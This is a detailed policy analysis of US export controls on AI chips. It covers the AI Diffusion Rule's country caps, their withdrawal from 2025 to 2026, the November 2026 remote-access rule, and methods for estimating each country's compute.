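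BIS never enforced the caps, so there is no direct evidence of how they would have affected Tier 2 countries. The closest comparison is China, which has faced much stricter controls since 2022, yet its developers have stayed within months of the frontier. A cap might therefore have delayed a Tier 2 developer with similar talent and money without preventing it from building advanced AI. But most Tier 2 countries have no domestic chip supplier like Huawei, so a milder restriction could have held them back more than a near-total ban held back China.

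People can use an AI model even if their country has no advanced chips. Heim said on the podcast that, under the rule, people could "still access all AI capabilities all around the world". The best evidence on which models they chose comes from a RAND study, *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026). It used estimates of web traffic from 135 countries to compare visits to the sites of major American and Chinese AI models between April 2024 and August 2025.

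Total visits more than tripled in that time, from 2.4 billion to almost 8.2 billion a month. Chinese models had about 3% of the traffic before DeepSeek released R1 and 13% two months later. Their monthly visits rose from 136 million in December 2024 to 763 million in February 2025. By August, their share had fallen to about 6%, while American models had 93%.

New chip supplies can't explain these changes, since nobody could have built enough data centres around the world in two months to quadruple the Chinese share. Users switched because a better Chinese model had become available, and they could reach it through a web browser.

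Wang and Siler-Evans found that Chinese models' share rose in every country they studied, but by more percentage points in Yemen (from 5.1% to 35.3%) than in the United States (from 0.4% to 4.4%). After R1 came out, Chinese models tended to have a larger share in poorer countries. The correlation with GDP per person was −0.25, so income accounted for only about 6% of the variation between countries.

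Wang and Siler-Evans also considered prices, the number of languages that models supported and the two governments' diplomacy, but none of these explained the pattern well. Chinese developers charged businesses between a sixth and a quarter of what American ones did, but about 98% of ChatGPT's users paid nothing. The researchers thought that Chinese models had not been good enough before R1, and they left open what drove people's choices afterwards.

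Web traffic leaves out use through mobile apps, by businesses that connect their own software to a model, and by people who download a model and run it themselves. Leaving out downloaded models probably makes Chinese models look less popular than they are, because more of them have published weights.

Other measures gave Chinese models a larger share. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Models Reportedly Hit ~15% Global Share in Nov. 2025* (2026) cites a Nikkei estimate that their global share rose from about 1% to 15% in a year. The change was even greater on OpenRouter, a service that developers use to reach many companies' models. Chinese models processed about 16% of the text on OpenRouter in August 2025, according to Wang and Siler-Evans. By March 2026, they had been ahead of American models for three weeks in a row and held the top four places, according to Lv's *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers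 by Global Usage* (2026). OpenRouter's customers pay for what they use and can switch easily, so they may be more sensitive to price than people who use a free chatbot.

Some of DeepSeek's highest market shares were in countries that could not lawfully import controlled chips. AM 590 The Answer's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* gives Microsoft's estimates of 56% in Belarus and 49% in Cuba, both under US arms embargoes. American AI services were restricted in such countries, and DeepSeek was often the default chatbot on phones from Chinese companies. The restrictions on American services seem to have affected which models people used, but they did not keep people from using AI.

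A model's country of origin also does not determine whose chips it runs on. Goujon and colleagues noted that American cloud companies and the AI search company Perplexity soon offered DeepSeek's models. A person in Brazil could therefore use a Chinese model on American chips in an American data centre. Control over chips gave the United States influence over that data centre but not over who developed the model. Another RAND paper, *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026), recommended that the United States compete for this kind of influence by supporting its own open models and adjusting its export controls.

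Caps could still have affected how much AI a country used. Heim compared AI systems to remote employees and argued that the number an economy could "employ" depended on its computing power. A Tier 2 country could have rented more computing power from abroad, but it would have depended on foreign companies and might have had to send them sensitive data. The caps would therefore have mattered most to governments that wanted to run a lot of AI on chips they controlled.

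### Whether caps would have pushed buyers towards China

Critics of the rule argued that if the United States limited sales to most of the world, China would sell to those countries instead. Heim considered this the most important objection. He replied that China had few chips to sell and that they were much worse than Nvidia's. He thought most countries would find it easy to choose the American side, but said that someone should recheck the evidence every six months or year.

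CSIS agreed that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term, but said that Tier 2 countries wanting to depend less on the US and China could pool their money to design specialised chips for particular industries, or build on RISC-V, a free, open standard for chip design. These chips could be useful without matching Nvidia's best, though CSIS warned that most RISC-V projects for AI were at an early stage. It expected countries to stay with American suppliers only while complying with US conditions was less burdensome than switching, other chips remained too inefficient, and China progressed more slowly than US officials expected.

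By 2026, Huawei was seriously looking for customers abroad. It was considering Latin America, according to Patrick's *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (2026), and was exploring Malaysia and Egypt. Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) reported that Malaysia was seriously evaluating Huawei's hardware for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million). Malaysia was considering the Ascend 910C but had not announced a supplier by early September, and Wang's *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (2026) reported that the number of chips was unclear.

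A Malaysian purchase of Huawei chips would be the first known case of a foreign government officially choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of the same story. US officials were also helping to prepare a competing bid against Huawei's for a government data centre in Egypt. Heim's claim that China was selling almost no AI chips abroad therefore remained largely accurate for more than a year, but Huawei had become a plausible supplier for at least some projects.

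The caps cannot directly explain Malaysia's interest, because the Trump administration had announced their withdrawal more than a year earlier. The project was meant to give Malaysia more control over its national data, which it could have wanted even without US restrictions. Still, the distrust of the United States that CSIS had predicted could have outlasted the rule.

The caps would not necessarily have forced Malaysia to buy from Huawei either. At CSIS's figure of about $25,000 per H100, the project's whole budget would have bought fewer than 20,000 H100s, or about 40% of the country's allocation. The caps would have been a problem if commercial data centres had used up the allocation first, which was likely because Malaysia had so many planned.

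Testing the objection properly would have required the United States to enforce the caps while Huawei had chips to export. In early 2025, BIS had published the caps, but Huawei had few chips to export. By the time Huawei was competing for foreign government contracts, the United States had abandoned the caps.

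## The rescission and the controls that followed

The United States abandoned the rule in stages over eighteen months. People used the word "rescinded" for most of those stages, but each had a different effect on exporters.

| State of the rule | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Announced as withdrawn | 13 May 2025 | Commerce said it would rescind the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations |
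| Not enforced | From 13 May 2025 | BIS staff had orders not to enforce the rule, two days before exporters had to comply |
| Removed from the regulations | 19 November 2026 | BIS deleted most of the text |
| Replaced | In part, on 19 November 2026 | Narrower licence requirements took the place of the worldwide one; nothing took the place of the country allocations or the weight control |

On the day of the announcement, Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that the department had rescinded the rule. The law firm Reed Smith's alert, *BIS Plans to Rescind Biden-Era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), more accurately reported that BIS had announced its intention to rescind the rule and still had to publish a notice in the Federal Register. In the meantime, Under Secretary of Commerce Kessler had told the bureau not to enforce the rule. Digital Policy Alert's database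 entry, *Department of Commerce rescinded Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, lists the rule as "revoked" on 12 May 2025, a day before the announcement and eighteen months before the deletion. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations still included the 25% limit on universal validated users in late August 2026.

Exporters therefore spent a year and a half under requirements that were still law but that BIS had promised not to enforce. Pillsbury wrote that companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, whether the May press release was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, which can vote to overturn them. If a press release could suspend a regulation without being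 a rule, Congress would not get to vote under the Act on the suspension.

BIS planned to finish this work by 30 September 2026, the end of the fiscal year, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026). BIS missed that date by seven weeks.

### What Commerce and the companies said in May 2025

BIS gave three reasons for withdrawing the rule: it would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with other countries. The third had the best support, because the European Commission had objected on the day the rule came out. The first was a prediction, as nobody had yet been required to comply with the rule. BIS also promised a replacement.

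Only some of the companies most affected had asked for repeal. Nvidia was one of them, and on the day BIS issued the rule, it called the rule misguided and complained that officials had drafted it in secret. Oracle's Glueck opposed both the caps and the security conditions. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the Trump administration in February 2025 to drop the caps on Tier 2 countries but keep the security standards for data centres. He argued that customers in countries such as Poland, India and Switzerland would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not count on getting enough American chips.

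Anthropic wanted to keep the rule and tighten parts of it. In April 2025, it asked the government to lower the number of chips that Tier 2 buyers could get without a licence and to give BIS more money for enforcement. It also proposed letting Tier 2 countries with secure data centres get more chips through agreements between governments. OpenAI had suggested in March that the government keep three tiers but open the top one to more countries.

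These positions matched the companies' commercial interests fairly closely. Nvidia sold the chips, Oracle had plans in Malaysia that exceeded the limits, and Microsoft had said in January that it could meet the security standards. Anthropic sold no chips and competed with Chinese developers who wanted them. Commerce dropped both the caps and the security standards, which was more than Microsoft had asked for.

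On the same day, BIS issued three guidance documents, which Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists:

- **Chinese chips.** BIS warned that chips such as Huawei's Ascend series had probably been made in breach of US export controls, so anyone who used them risked a violation too. Its first press release stated flatly that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world broke US rules. BIS soon replaced this with a milder warning about risk.
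- **Diversion.** BIS described warning signs that a buyer might pass chips on, and the checks it expected sellers to make.
- **Training AI models.** BIS pointed to its existing "catch-all" controls, which can require a licence for almost any item if the exporter knows it will serve a forbidden purpose, such as building weapons of mass destruction. A cloud company abroad could therefore need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer would train a model for such a purpose.

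Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* described the result as more customer checks in exchange for freer trade with countries the rule would have restricted. The third document was the government's main response to remote access for the next eighteen months. It was weak because cloud companies can see how many chips a customer rents but usually can't see what the customer's model is for.

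### Agreements with the Gulf states

The first large sales after the announcement came from negotiations between governments. During President Trump's visit to the Gulf that week, American companies announced deals in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Nvidia said it would begin by selling 18,000 GB300s to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies building data centres there. In November 2025, Commerce authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, with security and reporting conditions.

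The table compares these volumes with the 790 million TPP that the 2025 rule allotted to each Tier 2 country for three years. It assumes that the chips in the UAE agreement are about as powerful as Nvidia's B200.

| Agreement or approval | Chips | Million TPP | Multiple of the old country allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humain, first order | 18,000 | 1,080 | 1.4 |
| UAE, each year | 500,000 | 18,000 | 23 |
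| G42's share of the UAE total, each year | 100,000 | 3,600 | 4.6 |
| G42 or Humain, November 2025 approval | 35,000 | 2,100 | 2.7 |

The comparison exaggerates the change in policy, because neither country would have relied on its allocation alone. G42 could have applied for national validated status, which allowed up to 5,064 million TPP by 2027, but its reported share would have exceeded that in the second year. The American companies' share, 400,000 B200s a year or about 910,000 H100-equivalents, would have been even harder to fit under the old limits. To keep the first year's chips within the 7% limit for one country, the companies would have needed a combined total of roughly 13 million H100-equivalents worldwide.

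The reported UAE agreement was a political ceiling on future chip sales, while the two approvals of November 2025 allowed particular companies to receive particular amounts. Together, the approvals covered 70,000 chips, a seventh of one year's supply under the agreement.

Buyers in the Gulf now had to negotiate instead of relying on a published formula. A government with money to invest and good relations with the White House could get far more than the rule's allocation. Other governments no longer had a quantity that BIS had promised to approve, but in most of the world they didn't need one, because BIS was not enforcing the licence requirement there.

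### Export promotion and sales to China

In July 2025, President Trump ordered Commerce to create a programme for exporting "full-stack" American AI. Groups of companies would propose packages of chips, models, software and security for particular foreign markets, and the government would help the chosen groups with financing and diplomacy. The order did not waive export licences, but its focus on winning foreign customers implied that officials should worry more about Chinese suppliers moving into countries without American AI. The 2025 rule had mentioned that danger but gave more weight to large clusters in the wrong places.

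Bloomberg reported that same month that Commerce was drafting a rule to formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and require licences for AI chips going to Malaysia and Thailand. Sixteen months later, BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and imposed the licence requirement on those two countries and three others.

In January 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of denial for exports of some chips to China with case-by-case review, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The new policy covered chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed under a set limit. Nvidia's H200 qualified. It has the same processor design as the H100 and about the same TPP, but more memory.

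The Federal Register (2026) notice of 15 January set several conditions for the seller. It had to certify that American customers would still have enough chips, and an independent laboratory had to check each shipment before it left the United States. The Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers to keep barred organisations from using the chips remotely. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.

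That last condition was a ratio, like the limits on universal validated users, so the cap rose with sales to American customers. If American customers had bought 400,000 H200s, Chinese customers could have received up to 200,000, or four times the three-year allocation that the 2025 rule would have given India. Officials could still refuse any application within the 50% limit. Even so, China, the most restricted country under the old rule, could now potentially obtain this class of chip in quantities that the rule would have denied to ordinary buyers in most of the world.

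### The dispute over Chinese subsidiaries abroad

While BIS was opening a route for sales to China, it was unclear whether Chinese companies could buy more powerful chips through their subsidiaries outside China. BIS confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026 that the 2023 licence requirement for these subsidiaries still applied.

Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, says that Trump administration officials disagreed about whether the guidance closed a gap or restated an existing rule. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* sided with BIS, saying that the requirement had remained in effect and that the pause in enforcement was narrower than some companies may have assumed. Crowell & Moring wrote that the guidance closed an "ambiguity created by the AI Diffusion Rule rollback".

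The argument that there was no gap is based on BIS's intent. In May 2025 it had set out to undo what the Biden administration added that January, and the restriction on Chinese subsidiaries was older. The argument for a gap is based on the text exporters had to follow that summer. The AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten the passage that required a licence for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, and BIS had said it would not enforce that rule. A cautious exporter would have applied for a licence anyway, but one that wanted the sale had at least an excuse not to.

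Crowell & Moring's description fits best, because BIS would hardly have needed to issue guidance if the point had been obvious. Less than 13 months passed between the announcement and the guidance, although Tech Times described an "18-month enforcement gap". It wrote that the gap "may have" let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. That wording doesn't establish that any did, so it is unclear how much the ambiguity mattered.

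### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its long-promised rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, restricts chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies, requires licences for five more countries and tightens checks on chip manufacturers.

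In the text, BIS mostly uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order titled *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* told agencies to change the term. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is an ordinary AI chip, and "SI" does not refer to machines that surpass human intelligence.

BIS said in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the National Security Council and the Treasury Department had ordered and written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Stan (2026), *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

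Commerce issued the replacement rule without prior notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. The Biden administration had also issued the AI Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule, so companies had little more chance to argue about the replacement's text before it became law than they had with the original.

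#### What BIS removed and what it kept

*Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, has the most detailed list of deletions. BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement, the Tier 1 exception, the list of 18 partners, the small-order exception and the framework for validated data-centre users. It also deleted entry 4E091 for model weights, the definition of model weights, and the provision that extended US control to weights trained abroad on American chips.

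As Morrison Foerster noted, BIS kept the exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips. A chip made in Taiwan for a buyer in Warsaw is therefore still under US jurisdiction, although the buyer no longer needs a licence. Because BIS already has authority over such chips, it can easily extend controls to another country by requiring a licence.

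BIS also restored the pre-2025 licence requirements for arms-embargoed countries and for country groups D:1 and D:4, which US regulations also treat as risky. The January 2025 rule had merged those requirements into a worldwide one, so rescinding the rule without restoring them would have left a much larger gap in the controls than the disputed one for Chinese subsidiaries.

#### Five more countries

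Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

The requirement does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the seller reports the transactions monthly. Gayed gives 1 December 2026 as the start of the first reporting cycle.

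The treatment of buyers in Malaysia shows how far the new test differs from the old one:

| Company buying chips for Malaysia | Under the 2025 rule | Under the 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud company | Universal status, with at most 7% of its chips there; or national status; or a licence | No licence and no cap, if the reports are made |
| German cloud company | The same three routes | Licence |
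| Malaysian cloud company | Licence within the country allocation, or national status | Licence |
| Malaysian university buying 100 H100s | No licence, with a certificate | Licence, unless another exception applies |
| Chinese company's subsidiary | Licence, with a presumption of denial | Licence |

American companies gained the most. They can now place as many chips in Malaysia as they like, provided they observe the separate limits on serving Chinese customers. The German company is worse off in this market. Because Germany was one of the 18 partners, its companies had been treated nearly the same as American ones, but the new exclusion makes no allowance for companies from allied countries. The university is also worse off, because the exception for small orders no longer exists.

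The new licence requirement depends on where the chips are going. A Malaysian company buying chips for its own site in Poland does not seem to need a licence, whereas the 2025 rule would have required one for a large order because of where the company was based. Only companies headquartered in the arms-embargoed countries or Macau are still restricted regardless of the chips' destination.

Singapore's government responded within a day. Two ministries said they were studying the measure and talking to affected companies and US officials, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). Ang (2026), *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, quotes a spokesperson calling Singapore "a trusted international business hub" and saying the government did not condone companies that used their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws.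 Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, wanted "trusted access" for legitimate businesses, according to Ng (2026), *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*. BIS had just abolished national validated status, which would have offered something similar.

US officials had reason to look at Singapore because they suspected Megaspeed, a company based there, of passing Nvidia chips to China. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, almost ten times CSIS's estimate of the cost of a whole country's allocation.

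#### Remote access

The other main part of the rule deals with Chinese companies that rent chips instead of buying them. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a company that is headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The restriction depends on the customer's headquarters, not the data centre's location, so it covers a data centre in Norway that provides a Chinese company with more than that amount. Johnson mistakenly describes it as covering data centres in embargoed countries.

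Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, or 200 GB300s, which fill fewer than three of Nvidia's standard 72-chip racks. That is less than half of what one buyer could have received each year under the old small-order exception. DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model took about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours. A customer with 700 H800s, just under the threshold, could still do the same work in five and a half months.

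The threshold depends on the chips' combined speed, regardless of how long they are rented. A Chinese company that rents 10,000 H100s for one day exceeds it with only 240,000 chip-hours of use, while one that rents 700 for a year stays below it with more than six million.

Splitting an order between sites will not always keep it under the limit. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. BIS is less clear about how to count several customers. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s in the same building. Neither exceeds the threshold, but together they do. BIS refers in one sentence to computing power for "an entity" and in another to computing power for "companies". The data centre would need a licence under the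 second wording but not the first. Morrison Foerster suggested that operators consider separating the computing power that serves such customers, and expected the way BIS adds it up to be a main subject of public comments.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products in an online shop or posts on a social network, because it sees less danger in them. This matters for ByteDance, which CSIS expected to be a large tenant of Malaysian data centres. The exemption may apply when ByteDance uses a chip to pick videos for TikTok users, but the same chip could train a language model the following week. A data-centre owner would need to know which its customer was doing.

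Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the new rule works indirectly because BIS's old advice that remote use was not an export also covered renting computing power. BIS still regulates the movement of chips and has not simply reversed that advice, but it now asks what the data centre will do with the chips.

This works easily for new shipments but less easily for chips already in place. US regulations count a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a "transfer", so BIS can require a licence when a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer, even if no chips are moved. Data centres that already served such customers before the rule have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster called some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of these earlier arrangements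 "contestable". The wording of the penalty also suggests that BIS's leverage comes mostly from its control over future chip purchases. An owner that plans to expand needs continued access to Nvidia's chips, but one that is content with the chips it has may be willing to risk the restrictions.

Officials will consider applications case by case, with no presumption of denial. BIS describes the control as one on exports to overseas data centres, so it does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia.

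John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited "for years". The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" in the rule's text. The description is fair, because Chinese companies already needed a licence to buy the chips, and the new rule applies the same concern to renting them.

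#### Manufacturers and governments

BIS also made it harder for companies in the restricted countries to have advanced chips made elsewhere. Since TSMC's production for Huawei came to light, chip factories have had to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless the designer or the factory can show otherwise. The new rule removes some of the ways to rebut that presumption when the designer is in a country that needs a licence. A chip designer in Singapore may therefore face extra checks in Taiwan even if its product is harmless.

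BIS also said it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a downgrade of the country's status in the US export control system. It could also put foreign companies and individuals involved on the Entity List, which restricts their access to US goods. BIS did not define "tolerate" in the announcement, and US officials could find it hard to tell a government that lacks the inspectors to find smuggled chips from one that ignores the smuggling.

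### Whether the tiers have returned

The two rules sort countries and count computing power differently:

| | Rule of January 2025 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | TPP licensed to a country or held by a validated user | TPP that data centres provide to customers from arms-embargoed countries or Macau |
| Grouping | 18 partners and the United States; arms-embargoed countries and Macau; everyone else | Arms-embargoed countries and Macau; other countries under the restored requirements; five newly listed countries; everyone else |
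| Default for a country on no list | Licence for large orders, with approval up to the allocation | No licence for most buyers |
| Companies favoured because of their headquarters | Those from the United States and 18 partners | Those from the United States, in the five newly listed countries |
| Way to change group | BIS could amend the list of partners; assurances could double a country's allocation but not change its tier | The Commerce Secretary can add countries; BIS threatens to downgrade those that tolerate evasion |

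The US has arguably returned to country tiers. It again publishes lists of countries whose buyers need permission, favours companies based on where they are headquartered, and uses access to chips to influence how other governments enforce its rules. A cloud company in Singapore was in the middle group in January 2025 and is in a middle group now. It may be worse off, because the old system, according to Perkins Coie's summary, gave it a quota and a way for its government to double that quota.

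For most countries, though, the 2026 rule is a real change from the 2025 rule, which restricted every country not on a list of trusted ones. The new rule restricts only the countries on a list of those the US distrusts. Commerce Department officials now have to decide to restrict a country and defend that decision to that country's government. The new rule also sets no cap on how much computing power a country can have.

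Gayed calls the change one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy. That description is fair for Microsoft or a Polish data centre, but not for a Malaysian cloud company, because BIS had not been enforcing any licence requirement against that company for the previous eighteen months.

US export controls grouped countries before the AI Diffusion Rule and still do. The rescission ended the attempt to place every country in a single system with a published amount of computing power for each. The remaining groups are easier to extend than the rule's tiers were, and a country on no list today has less assurance about its status next year.

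## Measuring how much compute each country has

The AI Diffusion Rule capped computing power, or compute, in most of the world's countries. To judge whether such a cap matters, an analyst first needs to know how much compute those countries have, and people use the phrase "a country's compute" for three different quantities:

- **Located compute:** the chips inside the country's borders, whoever owns them.
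- **Owned compute:** the chips that belong to companies headquartered in the country, wherever the chips are.
- **Used compute:** the chips on which the country's companies, government and people run their own work, whether they own those chips or rent them.

One data centre can give three different answers. Oracle, an American company, has a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that serves the Chinese company ByteDance. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls this cluster the biggest variable in its estimate of the chips that Chinese companies use abroad. Suppose it holds the equivalent of 100,000 H100s and ByteDance rents all of them:

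| H100-equivalents credited to | Malaysia | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Located compute | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Owned compute | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Used compute | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |

Each row has the same total, so an analyst could use any of them to divide up the world's chips. But a list that mixes rows can count the same chips twice. For example, a list that credits Malaysia with the chips on its soil and China with the chips its companies rent would count the Johor cluster under both countries.

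Location, ownership and use can be split between countries in other ways. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent, another Chinese company, arranged to rent 15,000 of Nvidia's B200s from a cloud company based in Japan, in a deal worth $1.2 billion. Those chips are Japanese by ownership and Chinese by use, but they are not necessarily in Japan. Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators are also expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Caixin Global's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026). If one of them owned the chips in Johor and rented them to an Indonesian bank, China would move from the bottom row of the table to the middle one.

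Two people counting compute by owner or by user could get different totals unless they define those terms the same way. At OpenAI's large site in Abilene, Texas, Oracle is reportedly buying all the chips, while other companies own the site, so "owner" has to mean the owner of the chips. "User" is harder to define. If ByteDance answers a Brazilian's question on a chip in Johor, the user could be ByteDance or the Brazilian. It is more practical to count the company that decides what the chip runs, because nobody outside ByteDance could trace every question to a country.

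Whether to measure the compute located in a country or the compute it uses depends on the question. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), points out that a government can tax and inspect a data centre on its territory and make the operator work with local partners. But it adds that a Microsoft data centre in Kenya is still largely foreign-operated, and that the host country doesn't automatically control the models trained there. Located compute is therefore the better indicator of a government's bargaining power, while used compute is the better indicator of which AI systems a country's companies can build and run.

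US export rules have measured compute by location, ownership and use. The 2025 country allocation counted the chips located in each country, the limits on universal validated users started from what a company owned, and the November 2026 rule on remote access is based on the compute Chinese customers use.

### What BIS would have been able to see

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its table of each country's allocation and licensed total processing performance (TPP) as an online dashboard, and promised to track progress there regularly. It last updated the dashboard on 15 January 2025, the day it published the rule.

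Even with regular updates, the dashboard would have been a poor guide to the compute located in each country, because it left out validated users' chips. If Oracle had sent its chips to Johor under ordinary licences, BIS's stated method would have added 100,000 H100-equivalents to Malaysia's total, twice the allocation, but it would have added nothing if Oracle had held universal status. A figure near zero could therefore have meant that a country had hardly any chips, or that validated companies owned nearly all of them.

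BIS would have filled much of this gap with validated users' twice-yearly reports, which would have shown where the chips were and who owned them, and with the certificates for small orders, which would have identified the buyers. By combining these with its licences, BIS could have built a fairly complete register of the advanced chips that legally reached Tier 2 countries from 2025 onwards. Outsiders would probably not have seen most of it, because companies treat the size of their clusters as a commercial secret.

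The register would still have missed smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips, chips below the control threshold, and older chips belonging to companies without validated status. It would also have counted some chips that had a licence but had not arrived. Its information would have been weakest on who was using the chips, because only national validated users had to give BIS a list of their customers. For example, BIS could have known exactly how many chips Oracle had in Johor without learning from Oracle's reports that ByteDance was renting them.

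The stock of chips grew enormously just after BIS lost the chance to start this record. BIS can still ask companies what they own today, but reconstructing where each shipment went in 2025 would be much harder. The monthly reports under the November 2026 rule will recover a little of the information, for sales to American companies in five countries.

Other sources also lack data on who uses the compute. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute served companies headquartered in China, and none would say. It argued that the government should make cloud companies identify such customers, as the Biden administration had proposed in January 2024.

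### How researchers estimate the totals

Most independent figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. To estimate the world total, its *AI Chip Sales* uses each large chip designer's revenue and statements, along with estimated average prices, to work out how many chips the designer has sold. For example, if a company earned $10 billion from a chip that sells for $25,000, it sold about 400,000 of them. Epoch AI then converts each chip to H100-equivalents by comparing its speed on 8-bit numbers with the H100's.

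The total covers chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but not those from smaller designers. It includes chips that are not yet running in a data centre and old ones that owners have retired. For most individual chips, the top of the estimate's 90% range is about twice the bottom.

**Owners.** Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the total among companies. Google's and Amazon's own chips are easy to assign, because those companies kept almost all of them through 2025. Nvidia has many more customers, so Epoch AI combines several kinds of evidence, as in its estimate for Microsoft:

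1. Financial analysts put Microsoft's purchases at about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024.
2. Data-centre products made up about 88% of that revenue. Dividing 19% by 0.88 gives Microsoft between 21% and 22% of data-centre sales, and Epoch AI uses 21%.
3. The largest customers get discounts of 5 to 10%, so they receive about 3 to 6% more chips per dollar than the average price would imply. That raises Microsoft's share of the chips to about 22%.
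4. The shares of all the large customers have to fit Nvidia's own statements that such companies account for around half of its data-centre revenue. They also have to look plausible beside each company's capital spending.

The researchers then run the calculation thousands of times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs from plausible ranges, and report the median and the interval containing 90% of the results.

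This method works well for the largest companies but badly for most countries. Roughly a quarter of the compute from Nvidia's chips belongs to owners that Epoch AI can't list, mainly smaller cloud companies, and that quarter probably includes much of what Tier 2 companies own. Epoch AI also doesn't estimate where owners keep their chips. Nvidia reports sales for "sovereign AI", its term for projects meant to give a country its own AI capacity. These sales made up 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025, but Nvidia said the main customers were based in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK, and only Singapore was in Tier 2.

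Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a different method, which estimates OpenAI's compute from its electricity use. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI adjusted this figure slightly for rounding and for doubts about what it includes, then divided it among the chips Nvidia had been selling, according to how much power each draws. This gave 1.74 million H100-equivalents (90% range: 1.25 to 2.19 million). A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services gave 1.64 million, so the estimate seems sound.

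The evidence on Anthropic is weaker because its power figure, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, and OpenAI had a motive to slant its description of a rival. By power, Anthropic had about 75% as much compute as OpenAI, but it reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud services that year. Anthropic could have used cheaper chips or added much of its compute late in the year, which would explain the difference. Epoch AI covers only five developers in this way, all American, so its figures can't be added up to get national totals.

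Electricity also provides a useful check on claims about a country's compute. Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene site has 864 H100-equivalents for each megawatt its computing equipment can draw. At that density, a Tier 2 country's whole allocation would have needed about 58 megawatts, or about 74 with H100s alone, which do less work per watt.

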